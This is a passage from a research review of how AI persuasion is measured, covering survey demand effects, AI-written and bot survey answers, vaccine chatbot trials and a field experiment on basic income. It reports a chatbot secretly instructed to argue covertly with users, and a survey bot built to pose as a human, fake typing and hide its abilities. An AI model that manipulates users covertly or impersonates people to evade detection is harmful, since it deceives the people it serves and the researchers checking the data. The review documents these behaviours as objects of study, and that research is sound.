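The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested come closer to AI persuasion. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, even though it gave them the information they needed to cooperate with the researchers. But a warning about manipulation may also make participants think the researchers want them to resist, so it isn't a clean test of cooperation. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants that the researchers expected the AI to succeed.

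Real actions are a partial check on survey answers, because they require more from participants. In the petition experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for real British petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign a petition, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. They could stop at any stage.

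Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations in the first experiment by 8 pence, from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. It had only a small effect on a dull task in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. It seems unlikely that participants gave a campaign group their email addresses only out of politeness, but they did so in a study where the AI had just urged them to.

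These results don't show that people's attitude ratings were sincere. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the change in attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the gain in signatures (a correlation of 0.05). With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. But the AI also changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while it gained signatures mainly among those who did. Signatures are therefore good evidence that AI can prompt sympathetic people to act, but much weaker evidence that a sceptic who moves ten points on a scale has really changed their mind.

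The fourth experiment in the expert-persuader study made a more informative comparison. In it, 2,888 people talked with an AI, a professional fundraiser or a neutral chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. A wish to please the researchers could have increased donations in both persuasion groups, since both heard an appeal for the same charity, but it can't easily explain why the AI raised 15 pence more than the fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, when the same people received another £1, neither appeal had a detectable effect.

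### How many answers AI writes

Participants can paste a survey question into a chatbot and copy its reply. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They ran it in July and August 2025 with Americans who had approval rates above 98 per cent. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as often as there were questions requiring a written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

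Because the samples were small, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 19 per cent on Prolific and between 70 and 93 per cent on Mechanical Turk. In two other versions of the survey on Prolific, one longer and one that asked people not to use AI, the method flagged one person out of 100. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, whereas nobody on Prolific did, so a few people may have been running many accounts. The method can't distinguish people who had a chatbot tidy their grammar from people who let it make up their opinions.

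Sehgal and colleagues observed the behaviour more directly, by checking what members had typed into ChatGPT while taking a study. Of the 408 members, 68 per cent had used it to help with an answer at least once, but it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions, and 21 people accounted for nearly two thirds of those submissions. The rate didn't rise detectably over more than three years.

Use of other chatbots could put the true figure above 1 per cent, but choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate. Help from AI was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, and most conversation experiments are both. About half of the affected submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open text, so it would miss a chatbot's choice of a number on an attitude scale. Researchers also seem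 to catch little of this use. Among the submissions in which someone had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions, researchers had made a payment decision on 60, and they paid for all of them.

Some reported figures are much higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45 per cent of submissions to its authors' own studies, though Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper limit based on copying and pasting. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen some that came from AI. This is a count of researchers, so it does not give the share of answers affected.

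### Respondents who aren't people

A program can also take a whole survey without human help. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building one around OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program answered as an invented person with an age, income and party, remembered its earlier answers and could imitate human typing, including mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks and almost always declined tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as reciting the Constitution. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical one might pay $1.50.

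The program also guessed what researchers wanted. Westwood gave it an experiment that Mummolo and Peterson had previously repeated, on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy. When the country wasn't a democracy, support for an attack was about 9 percentage points higher among human participants and about 34 points higher among the program's invented people. In a second experiment, on welfare, the program exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

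Westwood's results do not show whether such programs are common on panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that he never tested whether his program could join a panel, build up a credible history and escape the panel's own checks. They have a point, since he generated most of the answers by feeding questions directly to the model. However, one of these critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

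The same company funded the main attempt to count automated respondents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their detector flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent on every other platform. The flagged answers were so poor that they looked like the work of old-fashioned bots rather than modern AI. In an earlier trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood replied, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

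A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4 per cent of people who took the tests in person failed. But people may concentrate better when a researcher is watching than they do at home, so some of the online failures could come from inattentive humans. A separate check on Prolific points towards the lower estimates. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video test that only 17 per cent of AI agents could pass.

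### How AI-written answers change an effect

A participant could paste each of the persuader's messages into a second chatbot and send back whatever it writes. The transcript would look lively, but AI would have written both sides. The effect on measured persuasion would depend on how the participant chooses the final rating.

If participants who use a second chatbot to write their replies barely read the messages and repeat their opening rating, the measured effect shrinks. Xu and Malkin found signs of such inattention: only 67 per cent of the people they flagged passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others. If participants let the second chatbot choose the rating, the effect could grow, because the chatbot may concede the argument or infer that the researchers expect a change. With enough such participants, an experiment could find a large effect even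 if the AI had persuaded no humans. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the groups comparable but doesn't ensure that the ratings come from people.

The next table shows what researchers would measure if a conversation really moved people 10 points. The shares of AI-written answers match the estimates by Sehgal and colleagues for Prolific and by Xu and Malkin for Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The 50-point movement is an invented, deliberately extreme case.

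| Share of answers written by AI | Measured effect if those answers never move | Measured effect if those answers move 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| 8% | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| 84% | 1.6 | 43.6 |

Published simulations also disagree about whether AI-written answers shrink or inflate estimated effects. Sehgal and colleagues cite one in which help from AI with 10 per cent of answers reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as would happen if the treatment had no effect on those answers. In another, help with 4.4 per cent of answers inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. This would require the AI-written answers to differ from the rest by about 52 percentage points, which is possible only if the chatbot has a strong and consistent bias.

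Researchers can make cheating harder by disabling copying and pasting. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the expert-persuader experiments, so a participant would have had to retype a chatbot's messages. That probably works on a panel where few people are trying to cheat. When Xu and Malkin did the same on Mechanical Turk, 29 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, and at least 27.5 per cent still appeared to use AI.

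Asking for answers written without AI may stop some automated respondents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial AI agents that can operate a web browser. Google's Gemini always refused to fill in the survey. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but it completed none of 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that second version in 7 of 30 attempts. A program built to deceive, like Westwood's, would presumably ignore the request.

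### What this means for each platform

Coppock's replications on Mechanical Turk predate ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have written the answers. The close match between those results and national samples is still good evidence about short political texts, but it doesn't show that Mechanical Turk works now. An AI persuasion experiment there today might mostly measure how one model responds to another, and even a large sample wouldn't fix that. Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues recruited there.

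On Prolific, AI-written answers are probably too rare to explain effects of around 10 points, although they could matter for an effect of one or two points. Participants' survey experience and the attention they are paid to give are more serious concerns there. These two factors bias results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is stronger. CloudResearch Connect, which supplied about half of the Americans in the presidential election experiment, seems similar, since CloudResearch also runs its own panels and checks its members over time.

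Marketplaces such as Lucid pass researchers on to other companies' panels. Gordon and colleagues found that human participants from marketplaces gave worse data than those from panels that recruit and manage their own members. The gap was several times larger than the effect of automated respondents or help from AI. Careless answers usually shrink a treatment effect, so if AI persuaded people less on Lucid than on Prolific, that wouldn't prove that Prolific's members are unusually persuadable. The participants on Lucid might have read less.

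The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Researchers don't seem to have published similar figures for the Japanese platform CrowdWorks, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't name the platforms they used in India. If one country's platform has more inattentive participants or AI-written answers than another's, people in that country could appear harder or easier to persuade when only the quality of the answers differs.

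## Recruits from outside panels, and chatbots in everyday use

A few experiments have recruited people through Facebook, schools or lists of registered voters, and so reached some who would never join a survey panel. Most of these experiments concern vaccines. One on a political issue also hid the persuasion inside a chatbot that people used for ordinary tasks over eight weeks.

### Covid-19 chatbots in Africa and Asia

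Rosenzweig and Offer-Westort, in *Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions*, studied Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria who had not been vaccinated against Covid-19. Their chatbot responded to people's concerns with scripted replies instead of using a language model. The researchers first tested several replies to each concern and kept those that worked best. They then compared the improved bot with one that sent fixed pro-vaccine messages in the style of a public-service announcement.

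The bot that answered people's concerns did more to raise their willingness and intention to get vaccinated, especially among those who had been most hesitant. One of the two researchers reports this in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*, which doesn't give the size of the effect. The result fits the British finding that a conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Because the bot didn't use a language model, the result doesn't depend on whether such models know less about Kenya than about Britain, but it also can't show how well one would persuade Kenyans. The researchers measured intentions and didn't check who got vaccinated.

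Recruiting this way is practical enough to repeat. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) reports another experiment run through Facebook Messenger in both countries, which tested ways to make people less likely to share false claims about Covid-19.

*Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports trials of vaccine chatbots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. A market-research company recruited the participants from its existing online panels, so the trials are not evidence from outside panels. The researchers sought people responsible for children or older relatives who were unvaccinated or had delayed vaccination, and randomly assigned 2,045 of them to use a chatbot for up to a week or to have no chatbot. Chatbot users could choose from common questions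 or type their own. The trials ran in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The results were mixed. Among Thai parents, 4 per cent of chatbot users lost confidence that the vaccines were effective, compared with 17 per cent of the comparison group. But in Hong Kong, 26 per cent of parents who used the chatbot became less inclined to vaccinate their child, compared with 12 per cent of the comparison group. In Singapore, 29 per cent of chatbot users lost confidence that the vaccines were safe, compared with 10 per cent. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which took part in the research, concludes in *Mixed effectiveness of chatbots in increasing COVID-19 vaccine confidence in Asia* that the chatbots had no overall benefit for vaccine confidence.

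Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Of the 34 comparisons between chatbot users and others in the paper's main tables, six were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. The two clearest results by far came from Thai parents. In one, 14 per cent of chatbot users lost confidence that vaccines work regardless of who makes them, compared with 55 per cent of the comparison group. The evidence for the apparent harm in Hong Kong and Singapore is much weaker.

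Dropout is a larger problem. Only 748 people remained in the analysis, 345 who had used a chatbot and 403 who had not. The chatbot prompted users to exchange at least ten messages, and they had to submit screenshots to receive a small reward. People who found the chatbot tedious or unconvincing had more reason to drop out than anyone in the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

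Lee and colleagues also report that the chatbots worked better for people without a college education. If so, a panel with too many graduates would understate the effect on the public. However, their statistical models seem to compare how much graduates and non-graduates improved overall, whether or not they had used a chatbot, which doesn't show whether the chatbot's effect differed between the two groups.

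### Parents in China

A trial in China came much closer to including everyone. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, worked with ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancers, and most Chinese parents have to pay for the vaccine. Teachers in 180 classes invited one parent of each girl to take part. About 90 per cent of the parents joined, not counting those whose daughters already had the vaccine or an appointment. The sample therefore included many people who would ignore an advertisement for a survey panel, although they came from only ten schools.

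The researchers randomly assigned whole classes. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from a database of checked information from Chinese health authorities. Coordinators sent these parents the link every four days. Parents in the other classes received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

Among the 2,671 parents who completed the study, 7.1 per cent of the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the comparison group. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group.

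The chatbot changed what parents did without detectably changing their willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. It raised their knowledge by 0.7 points on a ten-point test, and 49 per cent of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18 per cent of the comparison group. Nearly three quarters of the parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial, so the chatbot probably did more to help willing parents act than to persuade reluctant ones. The reminders alone may explain some of the effect, since the comparison group didn't receive them.

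### Why Western parents responded differently

In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. Parents in the United States, Canada and Britain changed their intentions but not their behaviour. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents whose children had not, or might not have, had the HPV vaccine. Some received no message, some read official health materials for at least three minutes, and the rest talked for three minutes to GPT-4o, which used either its default style or a more conversational one with shorter replies.

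Compared with no message, the written materials raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the written materials still had an effect. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

An earlier version of the paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, covers 930 of the parents. In it, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) estimated the chatbots' immediate effects at 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. They recruited the parents through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, so the two HPV trials differ in how and where they recruited people, but also in many other ways.

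| | China | United States, Canada and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Through class teachers | Two opt-in panels |
| Parents' views beforehand | 73 per cent willing to vaccinate | Average likelihood of vaccinating 28 out of 100 |
| Chatbot | Two weeks of access, with reminders | One conversation of at least three minutes |
| Comparison | Usual local promotion | No message, or official written materials |
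| Effect on willingness | None detected | Higher at first, but no longer detectable after 15 days |
| Effect on behaviour | More bookings and vaccinations | No detectable increase in vaccinations |

The finding that AI had no advantage depends on the comparison with written materials, which the Chinese trial didn't make. Sehgal and colleagues cite another American trial in which chatbots beat a government brochure by about 4 points. Parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure, but they talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve. Trials in one country can therefore produce different results because they compare the chatbot with different things. Three minutes of compulsory reading may also make written materials seem more effective than they are. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal questions whether all hesitant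 parents would choose to spend that long on an official web page.

The lack of extra vaccinations in the Western trial doesn't contradict the Chinese result either. Records confirmed vaccinations for 1.3 per cent of the Chinese chatbot group. At that rate, there would be only four confirmed vaccinations among a quarter of the Western sample (about 325 parents), too few to distinguish from chance. Most of the Chinese effect came from bookings, which the Western trial didn't count in the same way.

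The two groups of parents also faced different decisions about the same vaccine. Many Chinese parents wanted it but had to find a supply and pay for it, and a chatbot could tell them where to go. Most of the Western parents thought they were unlikely to vaccinate at all. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that greater trust in AI in China may have contributed, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to test that.

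### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

For the experiment on a political issue, Velez and colleagues recruited from lists of registered voters. In the summer of 2026, they emailed 4.97 million people in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a new chatbot. The study therefore differed from survey-panel experiments in both its participants and its setting.

They were still an unusual group. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and everyone who did had agreed to use a chatbot for about three months. Of the 3,160 people randomly assigned, 51 per cent were registered Democrats and 16 per cent Republicans, compared with 39 and 31 per cent of registered voters in the three states. The participants also voted more often than other registered voters but were similar in age.

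Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, which could search the web and remember their preferences much as commercial ones do. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations on any subject. The persuasion was about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when people ask about jobs or money.

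For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue briefly against their view on basic income, at most once per conversation and only when the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view, as in a standard survey experiment.

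Eight weeks of covert arguments moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The single open conversation moved them 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. The researchers also treated answers to one question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as votes on a ballot measure. The covert arguments shifted this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

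### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot had few opportunities to argue, mentioning basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert version had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 per cent had seen at least one mention.

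Velez and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by estimating the effect on people who actually received a covert argument for the assigned side. Assignment to the covert version raised the share who received one by 51 percentage points. Assuming that assignment had no effect on anyone else, the researchers divided the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51. The resulting estimate, about 0.07 standard deviations, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

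The rarity of covert arguments therefore explains the smaller part of the gap. If everyone who received one had moved as far as people did in the open conversation (0.36), the average effect would have been about 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. One reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences mentioning basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, while the AI's open argument ran to 212.

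People who received more of these arguments weren't persuaded more. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to make them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.9 conversations containing a covert argument, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up gradually.

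Fading probably contributed. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect was about 0.10. Membership of this group depended on what people talked about, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which gave it an advantage. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, a little over half of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. A similar loss here would leave about 0.20, which is still six times the covert effect.

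Before the main experiment, the researchers also tested whether their chatbot could persuade people at all. They paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with the chatbot, which was told to defend those effects to half of them and give the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further, so the chatbot could evidently persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

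Some participants noticed the covert arguments. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly keener to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All participants had also agreed to a consent form that said they might encounter persuasive information. If a warning makes people resist, as Orchinik and Rand found, the form could have reduced the effects of both the covert and the open arguments.

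The tenfold gap doesn't isolate the effect of moving an experiment from a survey into everyday life, because the treatment changed too. A chatbot slipped in a sentence or two for one group and argued at length with the other. The experiment didn't test the case in between, where someone chooses the subject, for example by asking a chatbot which candidate has the better tax policy, and gets a full answer.

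### The same issue on Prolific

The open conversation is also useful because it is a standard persuasion experiment on people recruited outside a panel. Before the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. The Prolific intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Participants | Persuasion | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
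|---|---|---|
| Prolific members | One open conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 (0.61 to 1.02) |
| Prolific members | One open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.75) |
| Registered voters | One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Registered voters | Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The voters changed their views about two thirds as much as Prolific members who talked to DeepSeek, and less than half as much as those who talked to Claude. This fits the suspicion that panel members are easier to persuade than other people. If recruitment explained the whole difference, a Prolific experiment on this issue would overstate the effect on these voters by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5.

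But the researchers didn't design this to compare groups, and other differences could explain the result. The voters had answered a question about basic income nearly every week for two months, which may have made their answers more fixed. A standard deviation may not represent the same amount of opinion change in both samples. The AI's instructions may also have differed.

The open conversation still moved the voters a long way in absolute terms, by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. That is within the range of the large British experiments on Prolific, although those covered hundreds of other issues. A wish to please the researchers could have inflated the figure, as it could on a panel. Even so, open conversations can clearly have large effects on people who are not professional survey-takers.

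### Getting people to talk

In everyday use, people rarely bring up politics with a chatbot. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the study ran during the campaign. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. A company that wanted its chatbot to change votes would have to wait for users to mention politics or risk annoying them by raising it first.

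A campaign could instead advertise a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this on Meta's platforms with two advertisements. One invited people to have a conversation, and $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations in which the person sent at least one message. The other offered people a dollar, and $96 of advertising produced 102 such conversations. Per dollar of advertising, the paid offer attracted almost four times as many people, though the researchers ran the advertisements one after the other and didn't randomly assign who saw which.

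Of the 102 people who sent a message in response to the paid offer, 29 sent only one. By comparison, the average persuasive conversation in the large British study lasted seven turns.

Even a low response can matter if the audience is large. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages, and about 57,000 votes. The vote estimate assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as Prolific members. The researchers suspect that a campaign would attract fewer people than they did, because university-sponsored surveys tend to get a better response.

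Other evidence suggests that people dislike the idea of AI campaigning but don't refuse to take part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side of that issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used human campaigners or an AI chatbot.

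People in both countries found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, by nearly 0.6 on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid its campaigns in future. But the use of AI had no detectable effect on their interest in taking part, and the results rule out an effect larger than about 0.2 in either direction. Stating that the aim was to persuade people reduced their interest by 0.23 in Britain and 0.18 in the United States. Only the British result was statistically significant, but the two are too close to suggest that the countries differ.

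Average interest in taking part was a little below the middle of the scale, at 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. This suggests much more willingness than the response to the Meta advertisements, where fewer than one person in a hundred wrote two messages. The difference may arise because the participants came from Prolific and only read about the conversation, so they did not have to spend time on it. The study is better evidence about how people judge human and AI campaigning than about how many would reply to either.

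### How self-selection changes the effect

Self-selection limits how many people a chatbot reaches and also changes how much their views shift on average. The average result of a paid experiment includes people who would never have chosen to talk to the chatbot.

Suppose a party offers a chatbot to 100,000 voters, half supporters and half opponents. As in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, its arguments move opponents much further than supporters, say 10 points compared with 2. An experiment that paid everyone to take part would find an average effect of 6 points. But people may prefer to hear from their own side. If 2 per cent of supporters and 0.5 per cent of opponents use the chatbot, it has 1,000 supporters and 250 opponents as users, and the average effect on them is 3.6 points. Averaged across all 100,000 voters, the effect is 0.045 points.

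In this example, low turnout reduces the effect by a factor of 80, and the change in who takes part reduces it by another 40%. Adjusting a paid experiment's result only for turnout would give 0.075 points, which is too high.

Selection could also make chatbot users easier to persuade than average, if they ask about an election because they haven't decided how to vote. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite, arguing that people who raise politics are usually the most politically engaged and have the most settled views. Both groups probably ask chatbots about politics, and their proportions may change as an election approaches.

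AI may also attract different people than human campaigners do. In Britain, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the more people avoided political conversations, the more favourably they viewed talking to an AI rather than a person. The American results leaned the same way but could be due to chance. People who saw AI as risky were less interested in talking to it in the United States, with no clear sign of this in Britain. A campaign's chatbot might therefore reach some voters who avoid canvassers but lose others who distrust AI.

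People who choose to start a conversation with a chatbot can leave whenever they like. If persuasion depends on how many facts the chatbot can supply, someone who leaves after one reply will be persuaded less than the same person would be in a paid experiment. Reweighting a panel to match the people who respond to an advertisement wouldn't correct for this, because the conversation is shorter.

Measuring the average effect on everyone offered a conversation would take a very large study. If one person in a hundred accepts and moves 10 points, that average is 0.1 points. If answers vary as much as they did in earlier experiments, researchers would need final ratings from about 760,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

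Measuring take-up and persuasion separately would be much cheaper. Researchers could advertise a chatbot, count how many people respond, and then randomly assign those people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. Fewer than 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 10 points, while an effect of 5 points would require about 300 in each. The difficulty would be getting final ratings from people who had already closed the chat.
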